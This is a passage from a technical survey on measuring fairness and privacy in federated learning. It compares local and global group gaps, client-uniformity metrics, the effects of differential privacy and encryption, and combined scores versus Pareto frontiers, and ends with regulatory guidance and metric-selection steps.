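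| Differences between clients | FairFed, largest local gap | FCFL, largest local gap | FairFed, global gap | FCFL, global gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.142 | 0.083 | 0.096 | 0.148 |
| Moderate | 0.126 | 0.067 | 0.097 | 0.130 |
| Small | 0.098 | 0.061 | 0.109 | 0.090 |

FCFL had the smaller local gap on all three datasets in the study, however much the clients differed. The other method had the smaller global gap on all three datasets when the differences between clients were large, on two when they were moderate and on none when they were small. This is consistent with the formula, since the local and global gaps can differ less when every client has a similar mix of people. However, when Zhang and colleagues compared FCFL with FedFB, another method that targets the global gap, the local and global gaps ranked the methods in opposite order on two of the three datasets even when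 the differences were small.

The first row also shows the pattern from the two-bank example in real data. With FCFL, no client had a gap above 0.083, but the gap over the whole population was 0.148.

*LoGoFair* adjusts a trained model's decisions using shared settings that control the global gap and settings chosen by each client that control the local gaps. On Adult with large differences between clients, it reduced the largest local gap to 0.049 and the global gap to 0.020. Its accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 83.8% for federated averaging and about 81% to 82% for the three older fairness methods. On ACSPublicCoverage, the new method of Duan and colleagues also had smaller local and global gaps than FCFL and FairFed, at about the same accuracy. On Adult, its global gap was much smaller than FairFed's (0.003 against 0.030), but its local gap was slightly larger (0.039 against 0.031). Where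 one method does best at both levels, an evaluator does not need to choose between local and global fairness. However, both new methods need to know a person's group when making a decision, and a bank may not be allowed to use that information.

The local figures from the two studies are not comparable because Duan and colleagues average the gaps over clients, while Zhang and colleagues report the largest gap. If 49 states have a gap of 0.02 and one has a gap of 0.50, the average is 0.03 and the maximum is 0.50.

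### Clients with conflicting biases

Most tests of fair federated learning assume that every client disadvantages the same group. *FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues, 2026) presents software for building datasets in which clients have different or opposing biases. The user picks a client, a group and a probability. The software then either deletes some of that group's records, to imitate under-representation, or changes their labels to the unfavourable one, to imitate past mistakes.

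For their main test, the researchers used US census data on income, with the 50 states and Puerto Rico as clients. They deleted records until each client's own model had a demographic parity gap of more than 0.09. The gap between men and women was larger in 22 clients, and the gap between white people and everyone else was larger in the other 29. They then trained federated models with plain federated averaging and with two methods that also try to reduce the gap between men and women. PUFFLE adds a penalty for the gap during training, and Reweighing gives some records more weight.

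Compared with the models that clients trained alone, federated averaging increased both the sex gap and the race gap for most clients. PUFFLE and Reweighing reduced the sex gap for every client but increased the race gap for most, with exceptions such as Alaska and Vermont. Their race gaps were still smaller than with federated averaging, which left most clients with a race gap above 0.25.

Whether the two methods made racial disparity worse therefore depends on the comparison. A state deciding whether to join the federation would compare the federated model with its own and find that joining increases the race gap. A federation that already uses federated averaging would find that PUFFLE or Reweighing reduces both gaps. A paper that reported only the second comparison would omit the reason some states might prefer to leave.

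In a second test, the clients' models were biased against different racial groups. The largest gap affected African-American people in 9 clients, Asian people in 2, Alaska Natives and American Indians in 16, and "Others" in 24. After federated training, "Others" became the worst-affected group in more clients. This shift was stronger with PUFFLE and strongest with Reweighing, while the race gaps shrank only slightly. Readers would miss such a shift if a report gave the largest gap without naming the group.

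These datasets are stress tests, and Heilmann and colleagues warn that the altered records no longer represent the states they came from. The experiments show that correcting unfairness on one attribute can leave a model less fair on another than the client's own model, but they don't show how often this happens in real federations.

Local gaps are also harder to measure than global ones, because each client has fewer people. When the researchers split Wyoming's records into five clients, the sex gap in the true incomes ranged from 0.21 to 0.27, but the race gap ranged from 0.40 to 1.00. A gap of 1.00 means that everyone in one racial group had a high income and nobody in another did, probably because some groups had very few people. A ranking by the largest local gap could therefore depend on a few people's records.

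Models with nearly equal performance over the whole federation can still differ in accuracy and fairness on individual clients' data. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) examined 50 such models on the data of five clients. The models' accuracy and demographic parity gaps varied more on some clients' data than on others', so the choice of model would matter more to those clients.

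### Equal performance across clients

Many federated learning papers use "fairness" to mean consistent performance across clients, which Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) call *cross-client fairness* in *FairGFL*. A model can be fair in this sense and still have large gaps between groups. For example, a diagnostic model could be 80% accurate at every hospital while making most of its errors on women.

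Performance differs between clients because the server averages updates that point in different directions. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a client as in conflict with the average if the combined update points away from the client's own, in which case applying it tends to increase the error on that client's data. Averaging can therefore improve mean accuracy while making the model worse for some clients.

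*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) measures uniformity in three ways: by the variance of the clients' accuracies, by the angle between the list of accuracies and a list of equal numbers, and by entropy. To calculate the entropy, the evaluator divides each accuracy by the sum of all of them to get shares s₁, s₂ and so on, and then computes

entropy = −(s₁ log₂ s₁ + s₂ log₂ s₂ + …)

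This is largest when all the shares are equal. Another common measure is *Jain's fairness index*, which for accuracies x₁ to xₙ is

J = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² / [n × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)]

It equals 1 if every client has the same accuracy and 1/n if one client has all of it.

Suppose a federation of three hospitals has to choose between two models. The first is 90%, 80% and 70% accurate at the three hospitals, and the second is 65% accurate at each.

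| Measure | First model | Second model | Ranked as better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.0067 | 0 | Second |
| Jain's index | 0.990 | 1 | Second |
| Entropy, in bits | 1.577 | 1.585 | Second |
| Worst client's accuracy | 70% | 65% | First |
| Mean accuracy | 80% | 65% | First |

All three measures of uniformity rank the second model highest, although it is worse for every hospital. Accuracy at the worst-served hospital ranks the models correctly, and it cannot fall when every client does better.

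The measures of uniformity can also disagree with each other. Jain's index equals 1 / (1 + c²), where c is the coefficient of variation, used earlier to measure uneven privacy risk. The index therefore depends on the spread relative to the mean, while the variance does not. If one model scores 90% and 70% at two clients and another scores 38% and 22%, the second has the lower variance but the first has the higher Jain's index (0.98 against 0.93). The angle always gives the same ranking as Jain's index, because its cosine is the square root of that index.

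Jain's index can rank models differently depending on whether it is computed from accuracies or error rates. Suppose one model has accuracies of 98% and 96% at two clients, and another has 70% and 60%. The first model has the higher index for accuracies (0.9999 against 0.994), but the second has the higher index for error rates (0.98 against 0.90), because the first model's error rate is twice as high at one client as at the other. Variance is the same for accuracies and error rates. The index also tends to look reassuringly high, since it cannot fall below about 0.89 if all clients have accuracies between 50% and 100%.

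*Benchmarking Mutual Information-based Loss Functions in Federated Learning* (S, Chothani and colleagues, 2025) applies Jain's index to each client's accuracy divided by its contribution to the shared model. The paper estimates contributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out credit. On this view, a client that contributes more should get a better model. If two clients both have 80% accuracy but contributions of 0.6 and 0.2, Jain's index is 1 for accuracy and 0.80 for accuracy relative to contribution. A small rural hospital and a large university hospital might well disagree about which version is fair.

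Their overall fairness score averages this number with three others, one of which is the clients' mean accuracy, so a model can score higher on fairness just by becoming more accurate. Another component is the median of the clients' equalised odds scores, which the researchers chose because outliers do not affect it. However, the outliers may be the clients whose patients the model treats least fairly.

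The worst client's accuracy is sensitive to chance. Suppose a model is exactly 80% accurate for each of 100 clients, and each client tests it on 50 records. By chance alone, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 65%, and the standard deviation across clients would be almost 6 percentage points. Averaging over the worst-served 5% or 10% of clients reduces this problem but does not remove it. Phones often hold only a few examples each, so much of the apparent unfairness between them may be noise.

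### Levelling down between clients

The simplest way to avoid choosing a uniformly bad model is to check the mean accuracy as well as the spread. *CRAFT* treats a small spread as uninformative if all clients have low accuracy, and compares spreads only between methods with similar mean accuracy. This rules out the 65% model, but it doesn't determine which method is better when one has a slightly lower mean and a much smaller spread.

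Such cases are common because many methods trade one against the other. The widely used method q-FedAvg gives more weight to clients with high errors. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* reports that the underlying approach made accuracy more uniform by all three of its measures without changing the average much. In *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging* (2021), a strong version of q-FedAvg had the lowest variance in a test with 100 clients, but it reduced accuracy for the best-served clients from 69.3% to 63.6% and the mean from 46.9% to 45.3%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the worst-served clients gained, which variance does not measure.

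A deeper problem is that some clients' data is harder to predict than others'. *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Erraji, Perrot and Bellet, 2026) shows that if every client must have the same loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), that loss can't be lower than the lowest the hardest client can reach. Suppose the best possible model for hospital 1 has a loss of 0.1, but hospital 2 has noisy labels and no model can get below 0.5 there. A shared model with equal losses must then have a loss of at least 0.5 at both, so hospital 1 has to accept a much worse model than it could have had.

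They propose comparing *loss gaps* instead. A client's loss gap is the shared model's loss on its data minus the loss of the best model it could train alone. If the shared model has losses of 0.2 and 0.6 at the two hospitals, and their own best models have losses of 0.1 and 0.5, the loss gap is 0.1 at each, so the shared model counts as perfectly fair. This measure suits a hospital deciding whether the federation gives it a better model than it could build by itself.

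Equalising loss gaps can still favour a model that is worse for every client. If another model has losses of 0.12 and 0.55, it is better for both hospitals, but its loss gaps of 0.02 and 0.05 are less equal. Erraji and colleagues found that, beyond a point, pushing harder for equal gaps no longer helped the clients with the largest gaps and only reduced overall performance. The measure also depends on a reliable estimate of each client's best loss. A small clinic can train a model that fits its few records almost perfectly, which would make the shared model's loss gap look larger than it really is.

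*Semi-Variance Reduction for Fair Federated Learning* (Malekmohammadi and Yu, 2024) proposes penalising only the clients whose losses are worse than average, to avoid holding back the best-served clients. In its experiments, this improved both fairness and average performance. When used as a metric, however, *semi-variance* has the same flaw as variance. It is 0 for the model with 65% accuracy everywhere. If the most accurate hospital in the example improved from 90% to 100% and nothing else changed, the average would rise, the other two would fall further below it, and the semi-variance of the accuracies would nearly double.

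Methods that close gaps between groups can also level down inside clients. Duan and colleagues' method meets its limits on these gaps by randomly replacing some of the model's answers with a fixed answer, at a rate that depends on the patient's group and client. On the skin images, meeting both the local and the global limit reduced accuracy from 75.4% to 69.4%, and a patient who loses a correct diagnosis this way does not benefit from the smaller gap.

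### Calculating a global metric from local counts

The server in a federation does not have the clients' records, so it has to compute global metrics from what the clients report. Usually, each client calculates the metric on its own data, and the server averages the results, weighting each client by its number of records. *FLAM* (Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues, 2026) shows that this average often differs from the metric calculated on the pooled data.

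Precision averaged across clients can differ from precision over the whole population. Suppose hospital 1 tests a model on 900 patients and flags 10, of whom 9 are ill, while hospital 2 tests it on 100 patients and flags 50, of whom 10 are ill. Precision is 90% at hospital 1 and 20% at hospital 2, so the average weighted by number of patients is 83%. But the two hospitals together flagged 60 patients, of whom 19 are ill, so precision over all patients is 32%.

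The average is wrong because precision is a share of flagged patients, not of all patients. Averaging local rates works only if each client is weighted by its share of the rate's denominator. For accuracy, the denominator is all records, so the usual weights are correct. Stricker and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with four clients. Accuracy matched the pooled value exactly, but one version of precision was off by up to 0.39, and R², a measure of how well a model predicts quantities such as solar power output, was off by up to 0.26. The errors were larger when the clients' own results differed more.

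Their solution is for each client to send the counts from which the server can calculate the metric:

1. Each client runs the model on its test data and counts the outcomes, such as true positives and false positives.
2. It sends these counts to the server.
3. The server adds up each count over all clients.
4. It calculates the metric once, from the totals.

R² needs an extra step because every client must use the average of the pooled data instead of its own. Stricker and colleagues tested only performance measures, but the same procedure works for group fairness. For each group, a client counts its qualified and unqualified people and how many of each the model selects. The server can then calculate the global demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds gaps from the totals. In Duan and colleagues' version, each client sends the share of its records in every combination of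 group, label and prediction, and the server scales these shares by the client's size.

No average of local gaps can replace these counts. In the first two-bank example, both local gaps are 0, so any average of them is 0, but the global gap is 0.24. Averaging each group's selection rates across the banks also fails if the weights are the banks' total numbers of applicants, because both groups then get a rate of 40% and the gap is again 0. The correct weights for group A are 80% and 20%, because 80 of its 100 members applied to bank 1.

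Counts can reveal private information. If a clinic reports one Black patient with a rare disease and no true positives in that group, anyone who can identify the patient also learns that the model missed the disease. Stricker and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods for combining clients' numbers without revealing them individually, and Duan and colleagues tested adding noise to the statistics. Secure aggregation would give the server the totals it needs to calculate the global gap, but it would hide which clients have large local gaps. Each client could still calculate its own gap, but the federation would have to rely on clients to report it.

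## Measuring privacy and fairness on the same systems

Protecting people's records can change how well a model works for them, and measuring its performance for each group can reveal information about those records. An evaluator who tests privacy on one version of a system and fairness on another will miss both effects.

### How clipping and noise affect small groups

DP-SGD protects records by adding two operations to each training step. *Clipping* shrinks any record's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit. The method then adds random noise, in proportion to that limit, to the sum of the gradients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed how the combination can hurt a small group. They trained a network on handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500, leaving about 6,000 of each other digit. The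 damage builds up in five steps:

1. A batch of 256 images contains two or three 8s on average, but about 28 images of any other digit.
2. The network is worse at recognising 8s, so their gradients are longer. Early in ordinary training, the average length was 12 for the 8s and below 3 for the other digits. The 8s in a batch therefore pull on the weights with a combined strength of about 28 (2.3 × 12), and another digit with up to 84 (28 × 3), or three times as much.
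3. Clipping limits each image's gradient to a length of 1. The 8s now contribute at most 2.3 and another digit up to 28, or twelve times as much.
4. The noise is equally large whatever the batch contains, so it drowns out more of what the 8s contribute.
5. The network learns little about 8s, so their gradients stay long and clipping keeps shrinking them. After 60 passes through the data, the average length was still 110 for the 8s, compared with 11 for the other digits.

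Accuracy on the 8s was 97% with neither operation, 93% with one, and 77% with both. Accuracy on the 2s fell only from 99% to 98%.

Private training can also affect clients unequally. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a federated model to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users, clipping each user's update and adding noise. This private model and an ordinary one were both about 18% accurate overall. But the private model did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and much better for those with very small vocabularies, because it mostly predicted very common words. Users who write only such words send small updates, which clipping leaves unchanged.

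Differentially private training does not always reduce accuracy most for the smallest group. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that accuracy fell by 68 percentage points for a rare class of images and by 7 for the common ones, but on two other datasets the minority did not always lose more. Later work summarised in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) links the accuracy loss to high gradient norms, which a large group can also have if its data is complex.

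Adding noise can widen the gap, but with enough noise a model becomes nearly random for everyone and the gap can close again. This is another form of levelling down. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) finds that a lower clipping limit can delay the widening, since it allows less noise for the same privacy budget.

### Why only some metrics show the damage

Suppose a small group has 100 qualified and 900 unqualified people. Private training makes the model's predictions for this group less certain, so it predicts the more common label, "not qualified", more often.

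| Small group | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Unqualified people selected | 90 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Selection rate | 17% | 8.5% |
| Precision | 47% | 47% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 89.5% |

If a larger group keeps the rates in the first column, the equal opportunity gap grows from 0 to 40 percentage points and the demographic parity gap grows from 0 to 8.5 points. The precision gap stays at 0, and the model becomes slightly more accurate for the smaller group despite harming it.

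*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) found mixed results of this kind in real data. The study compared ordinary training with DP-SGD at epsilon 5, using the settings that worked best for the ordinary model and the clipping limit that gave the best accuracy. The table shows which gaps between two groups widened significantly under DP-SGD.

| Gap | Adult (income) | LSAC (bar exam) | COMPAS (re-arrest) | ACSEmployment (jobs) | CelebA (faces) |
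|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Worse | No | Worse | No | Worse |
| Demographic parity | Worse | No | No | Worse | No |
| Equalised odds | Worse | No | No | Worse | Worse |
| Precision | No | No | Undefined | No | No |

ACSEmployment follows the pattern of the invented example. On COMPAS, precision was undefined because a model gave everyone the same prediction. Such a model has no demographic parity gap, so the "No" for COMPAS offers little reassurance.

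The results also depend on how the researchers chose the clipping limit. When they chose it by the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy, the demographic parity and equalised odds gaps became significantly worse on COMPAS but were no longer significantly worse on Adult.

Demelius and colleagues found that tuning the other settings for private training too only sometimes removes most of the harm, although an earlier study had suggested that it generally does. Tuning for accuracy removed the increase in both gaps on Adult but improved no fairness metric on ACSEmployment. Trying many settings on the same records also leaks some information about them, and a complete privacy budget would have to include that leakage.

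### Noise and encryption in one experiment

Encryption does not require noise in the model, so it might avoid these costs. Wasif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, compared three kinds of protection:

- differential privacy at epsilon 8, with noise added by either the clients or the server;
- *homomorphic encryption*, which lets the server combine updates without decrypting them;
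- *secure multi-party computation*, in which clients split each update into shares that reveal nothing separately.

The experiments used 50 simulated clients and four datasets: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, 4,320 brain scans for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, and 284,807 card payments. They covered both even and uneven splits of each dataset among the clients. The training method was q-FedAvg, which gives more weight to clients with high losses as its setting q rises. The values of q were 0 (ordinary federated averaging), 1, 5 and 10.

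The main fairness measure was the variance of the clients' losses. One privacy measure, gradient leakage, was the average change in a client's gradient when one record is added or removed. The other was a membership-inference score. Lower is better on all three. The table gives results for unevenly divided data at q = 1.

| Dataset | Protection | Loss variance | Gradient leakage | Membership score |
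|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Noise from the server | 0.164 | 0.0055 | 0.48 |
| Digits | Homomorphic encryption | 0.091 | 0.0040 | 0.76 |
| Digits | Secure computation | 0.091 | 0.0010 | 0.77 |
| Brain scans | Noise from clients | 0.055 | 0.0072 | 0.71 |
| Brain scans | Homomorphic encryption | 0.046 | 0.0042 | 0.94 |
| Brain scans | Secure computation | 0.052 | 0.0010 | 0.77 |
| Card payments | Noise from clients | 0.00004 | 0.0098 | 0.60 |
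| Card payments | Homomorphic encryption | 0.00004 | 0.0040 | 0.76 |
| Card payments | Secure computation | 0.00004 | 0.0010 | 0.87 |

Wasif and colleagues conclude that the two cryptographic methods, homomorphic encryption and secure computation, balance privacy and fairness better than differential privacy, especially when clients' data differ. Some of their fairness results support this. On the unevenly divided digits, raising q from 0 to 10 cut the loss variance from 0.079 to 0.003 under homomorphic encryption, but raised it from 0.063 to 0.093 under differential privacy with noise added by the server. On the brain scans, however, differential privacy with noise added by clients gave a lower loss variance at q = 0 than either cryptographic method (0.0009, compared with 0.0020 for homomorphic encryption and 0.083 for secure computation).

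The conclusion about privacy depends on the measure. Noise has the highest gradient leakage on all three datasets in the table, but also the lowest membership score.

The simulated attacker's access explains much of this. Wasif and colleagues assume an attacker who observes all model updates and gradient exchanges but never the raw data. Encryption is meant to hide individual updates from the server, so an attacker who can read them has already bypassed it. The formula for the membership score uses only the model's confidence in its answers, which encryption barely changes. The two cryptographic methods therefore probably score close to a model with no protection.

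Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Strengthening the homomorphic encryption by raising its main parameter from about 4,000 to 16,000 barely changed the membership score on the unevenly divided digits, which went from 0.75 to 0.73. When clients added the noise, tightening epsilon from 8 to 2 lowered the score from 0.48 to 0.33.

The membership scores are only a rough guide. The formula takes half the average difference between the model's confidence on training records and on other records, so its maximum is 0.5, but many reported scores are higher. The paper also describes the score as the share of correct guesses minus false positives, which is a different quantity. It reports both 0.52 and 0.62 for what appears to be the same encrypted model on evenly divided digits.

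The claim that a looser privacy budget improves fairness is also doubtful. The loss variance fell on the card-payment data, but on the unevenly divided digit data it rose from 0.015 at epsilon 2 to 0.073 at epsilon 8, although the text describes this as a fall. All the fairness measures compare clients, so the experiments cannot show whether encryption is fairer to women or to minority patients.

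Encryption barely changes the model, so it preserves fairness but does little to stop the finished model from leaking information about its training data. A federation concerned only about its server may well prefer encryption, but one that releases its model to outsiders still needs another defence. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends using secure aggregation to hide individual updates and adding differential privacy when a federation needs a formal privacy guarantee.

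*Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework* (Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial exception, arguing that one common type of homomorphic encryption makes small random errors that themselves provide some differential privacy. The amount of protection depends on the encryption settings and the number of clients, so a federation would have to calculate the resulting epsilon before relying on that protection.

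### What fairness statistics can reveal

Some fair training methods, including FairFed, require each client to report its own fairness gap in every round. Bendoukha and colleagues showed that such a figure can help with membership inference. An attacker who knows how unequally a model treats two groups can build imitation models with a similar gap, and these better predict how the real model behaves on its training records.

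On the Adult census data, matching the equal opportunity gap raised the attack's average accuracy from 50% to 63%.

The proposed remedy is to encrypt the clients' gaps so that the server can use them without reading them. Encrypting both the gaps and the updates added about 5% to the running time on Adult. The encryption does not protect a gap that the federation later publishes for the finished model.

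Duan and colleagues tested a different remedy on their method for correcting a model's decisions. Before sending the share of its records in each category, a client adds random noise from a Laplace distribution. For a client with n records, the average size of the noise is

1 / (n × epsilon)

At epsilon 0.05, a hospital with 10,000 records would send shares that are off by 0.2 percentage points on average, while a clinic with 100 records would be off by 20 points. Both errors correspond to about 20 people, which hardly matters in a group of 2,000 but can swamp a group of 10. Noise in the fairness check, like noise in training, therefore affects small groups most.

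On Adult, with two clients, the test gave these results:

| Epsilon | Average local gap | Global gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.019 | 0.015 | 81.3% |
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 81.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 81.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.072 | 82.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.072 | 81.5% |
| Federated averaging, no correction | 0.287 | 0.215 | 84.8% |

These are the demographic parity gaps that remain after a correction based on noisy statistics. Even at epsilon 0.05, the correction removed about two thirds of the global gap and three quarters of the local one. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) reports the same trade-off for its own method, which left larger fairness violations under stricter privacy budgets.

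Despite the small epsilons, the guarantee covers only single records, not everything a client holds. It applies only to the statistics, because the clients trained the model without noise. A correctly classified record counts towards two of the shares a client sends, so the total budget for the statistics should be at least twice the stated epsilon.

Noise can also distort a ranking when the federation measures only fairness. A gap cannot be negative, so random errors tend to make a very small gap look larger. If one system's statistics are noisier than another's, that system may look less fair even though both treat people equally.

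### Why a combined score is fragile

An evaluator with one privacy measure and one fairness measure might want to add them together. Suppose an attack on system A has a true positive rate of 0.02, and the system's model has a fairness gap of 0.10. For system B, the true positive rate is 0.06 and the fairness gap is 0.04. Lower is better for both measures.

| Way of combining | System A | System B | Ranked as better |
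|---|---|---|---|
| Add the raw numbers | 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 | 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10 | B |
| Divide by baselines of 0.10 and 0.40 first | 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 | 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 | A |

The baselines might come from an unprotected model with an attack rate of 0.10 and a fairness gap of 0.40. Dividing by them puts the measures on a common scale, but it also builds in an unstated choice to count a point of attack success four times as much as a point of fairness gap. The two systems tie when it counts 1.5 times as much, so A is preferable if privacy gets more weight than that, and B if it gets less.

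Another common method scales each measure so that the best system in the comparison gets 0 and the worst gets 1. With only A and B, the result is a tie, because each is best on one measure. Adding a third system breaks the tie, even if nobody would choose it:

- If the third system has an attack rate of 0.50 and a gap of 0.05, the difference between A and B in attack rate shrinks to almost nothing on the new scale. B wins, by 0.08 to 1.
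- If it has an attack rate of 0.03 and a gap of 0.60, the difference in fairness shrinks instead, and A wins by 0.11 to 1.

### Showing the systems that no other system beats

The alternative is to report each measure separately and remove a system only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining systems form the *Pareto frontier*. A and B are both on it, but a system with an attack rate of 0.07 and a gap of 0.06 would not be, because B is better on both measures and would rank higher whatever weight each one gets.

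The frontier still depends on which measures the evaluator includes. In Wasif and colleagues' results for card payments, all three kinds of protection had the same loss variance. Secure computation beats the other two if gradient leakage is the only privacy measure, while noise from clients beats the other two if the membership score is the only one. With both measures included, no method beats another.

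A system can be on the frontier without being good. A model that approves every applicant reveals nothing about its training data and has no demographic parity gap, so no system can beat it on those two measures. Adding accuracy as a third measure shows that this model is useless but leaves it on the frontier, so evaluators also need a minimum acceptable accuracy.

Some private training methods adjust the clipping limit as they go, and may set it so low that they suppress the long gradients of minority groups. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) proposes keeping the limit above a chosen minimum. This method lies on the frontier of overall performance and unequal impact, but the frontier is empirical, so an untested method could still beat it.

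Tiny differences can also decide whether a system is on the frontier. On the unevenly divided digits, secure computation had a slightly higher membership score than homomorphic encryption (0.77 against 0.76). When only membership score and loss variance are compared, it stays on the frontier only because its loss variance was 0.0002 lower (0.0909 against 0.0911). An evaluator can avoid this by repeating the training several times and treating two systems as tied on a measure when they differ by less than the variation between runs.

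## Choosing metrics for a particular deployment

When neither of two systems beats the other on every measure, the choice of metric can decide which one a federation uses. It is safer to first identify the people the system could harm, and then choose a metric that would detect that harm. Evaluators may instead pick a metric because earlier papers used it or because they already have the data for it.

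### The case against convenient metrics

In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) examined 121 papers on fairness and bias in federated learning, recording how each one defined fairness, what real use it was meant for and what data it used for testing. They found that many definitions suit the system's performance or the developers' convenience better than the needs of the people affected. Papers motivated by healthcare or finance usually tested their methods on standard datasets split among artificial clients. Fewer than 10% used data from a specific field of use.

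One of their examples is "collaborative fairness", the view that clients who contribute more should get a better model. Some methods based on it deliberately give a worse model to clients that contribute little. A clinic may contribute little because it is poor, or because its patients are unlike everyone else's. Its patients then get worse diagnoses, and this counts as fair under the metric. Taik and colleagues say that such rules mainly protect the system against freeloaders.

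They want developers to ask, at every stage, who could be harmed and by which errors. At the evaluation stage, this means asking which metrics to use, what data to test on, who the metrics matter to, and how often to repeat the tests.

These questions do not rank models, and a federation choosing between two candidates needs numbers it can compute. Some of the harms on the researchers' list, such as loss of trust, have no agreed measure. Taik and colleagues accept that artificial clients make experiments repeatable, and that the server often cannot see people's ethnicity or what happened to them after a decision. These are good reasons for an evaluation to end with computable metrics, but it doesn't have to start with them. An evaluator who starts from the available data will probably never list the harms that the data cannot show, and readers will not know that anything is missing.

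### Six decisions in order

1. *Name the harm, who could cause it and what they can see.* "Loss of privacy" is too vague to measure. "An employer uses the published model to find out that an applicant was treated for depression" identifies an outsider, the finished model and membership inference.
2. *Fix the privacy unit.* The applicant in this example needs protection for all of their records, because any one of them would reveal the treatment.
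3. *Decide which error hurts whom.* A missed cancer harms an ill patient, so the evaluator should compare true positive rates. A false fraud alert blocks an honest customer's card, which makes false positive rates more important.
4. *Find out who makes the decision and who answers for it.* If each bank approves its own loans, the local gap matters most. If a national agency distributes places on a programme, the global gap does.
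5. *Check which data the evaluator can lawfully hold.* If the law or a lack of records rules out the best metric, the evaluator should say so and use the closest substitute.
6. *Choose one primary metric for each harm and a few secondary ones.* The primary metric ranks the systems. The secondary metrics catch damage that it cannot detect, such as a gap that closes because one group does worse. Each secondary metric needs a limit, set before anyone sees the results.

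The sixth step uses a separate metric for each harm because the people involved often have different interests, and a single score would hide the conflicts between them. Taik and colleagues give the example of banks that train a fraud model together. Each bank wants the model to work on its own payments, its customers want equal treatment across groups, and a bank that serves a minority population could lose out if the federation rewards banks according to their contribution.

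### What regulators ask evaluators to show

European and British data protection authorities list attacks that an evaluator should consider, but they set no pass mark for them. In their briefing on federated learning, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish authority say that evaluators have to assess both the finished model and the local models that clients send during training, and that they should determine the risk when the system is first designed. On fairness, they recommend monitoring the make-up of each client's training data but do not name a metric. They describe the briefing as factual and not as a policy position of the Supervisor.

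The UK's Information Commissioner's Office gives similar advice in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024). It asks organisations to consider attackers who observe gradients, follow the model's changes over time, see a single client's update or manipulate the model. It also recommends testing at each stage whether a determined person could identify someone in the data, known as a "motivated intruder" test.

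The EDPB (2024), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, wants authorities to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. EDPB slides (2025) list the attacks a model should withstand, including membership inference and reconstruction.

*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, goes into more detail. A company that wants to treat its model as anonymous, and therefore outside EU data protection law, must show that the likelihood of re-identifying anyone is "insignificant". It has to document its defences against attackers ranging from weak to strong and, in most cases, report the results of actual attacks. CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and then trying harder ones.

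In CNIL's example, a hospital adapts a language model to write medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text used in the first stage of training, but none from the patients' records. The hospital can either stop testing and assume that an attacker could extract the patients' data just as easily, or try harder attacks to find out how likely that is.

CNIL also warns that a model that resists one attack technique may not resist another. An evaluator can rank systems by one primary privacy metric, but would still need to test a wider range of attacks to support a claim of anonymity. Rare records need particular attention. CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from where people live and other data, and says that including patients from under-represented areas is enough reason to run attack tests.

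Domingo-Ferrer (2025) questions this kind of regulation's assumption that releasing a model is about as risky as releasing its training data. Someone who has only the model still has to carry out an attack. This is a fair objection to rules that presume leakage, but a weaker one to CNIL's method, which usually requires providers to test for it.

Fairness tests raise a different legal problem because they may need the sensitive data that privacy law restricts. A European Union regulation adopted in July 2026 added an article to the AI Act on using special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. Providers of high-risk AI systems may use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic records, would not work. They must not let other parties access the data, and must delete it when they have corrected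 the bias or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first. Providers of other systems, and organisations that use AI systems, may do the same for biases likely to threaten health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. This permission does not require them to run such tests.

The ban on access by others suits a federation in which each client counts its own outcomes by group and sends only the counts. Very small counts could still identify someone, so a federation should not assume that every count is exempt from the ban.

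### Two illustrations

The table applies the six decisions to two illustrative cases, a hospital network and a keyboard. The hospital network is invented, while the keyboard draws on Google's published account of a real one.

| Decision | Hospital network | Phone keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Main harms | The model misses a cancer; someone learns that a person was examined for cancer | Someone learns what a person typed; the keyboard suggests the wrong words |
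| Who could cause the privacy harm | The contractor that runs the server | The server's operator, or anyone who obtains the model |
| Privacy unit | All of one patient's records | Everything on one phone |
| Most harmful error | A missed diagnosis | A poor suggestion |
| Who decides | Each hospital, for its own patients | The company, for all users |
| Data on groups | Sex, age and sometimes ethnic origin, held by each hospital | Language and location only |
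| Primary metrics | Largest local equal opportunity gap; share of members found at a 0.1% false positive rate | Client-level privacy budget; accuracy for each language and location |
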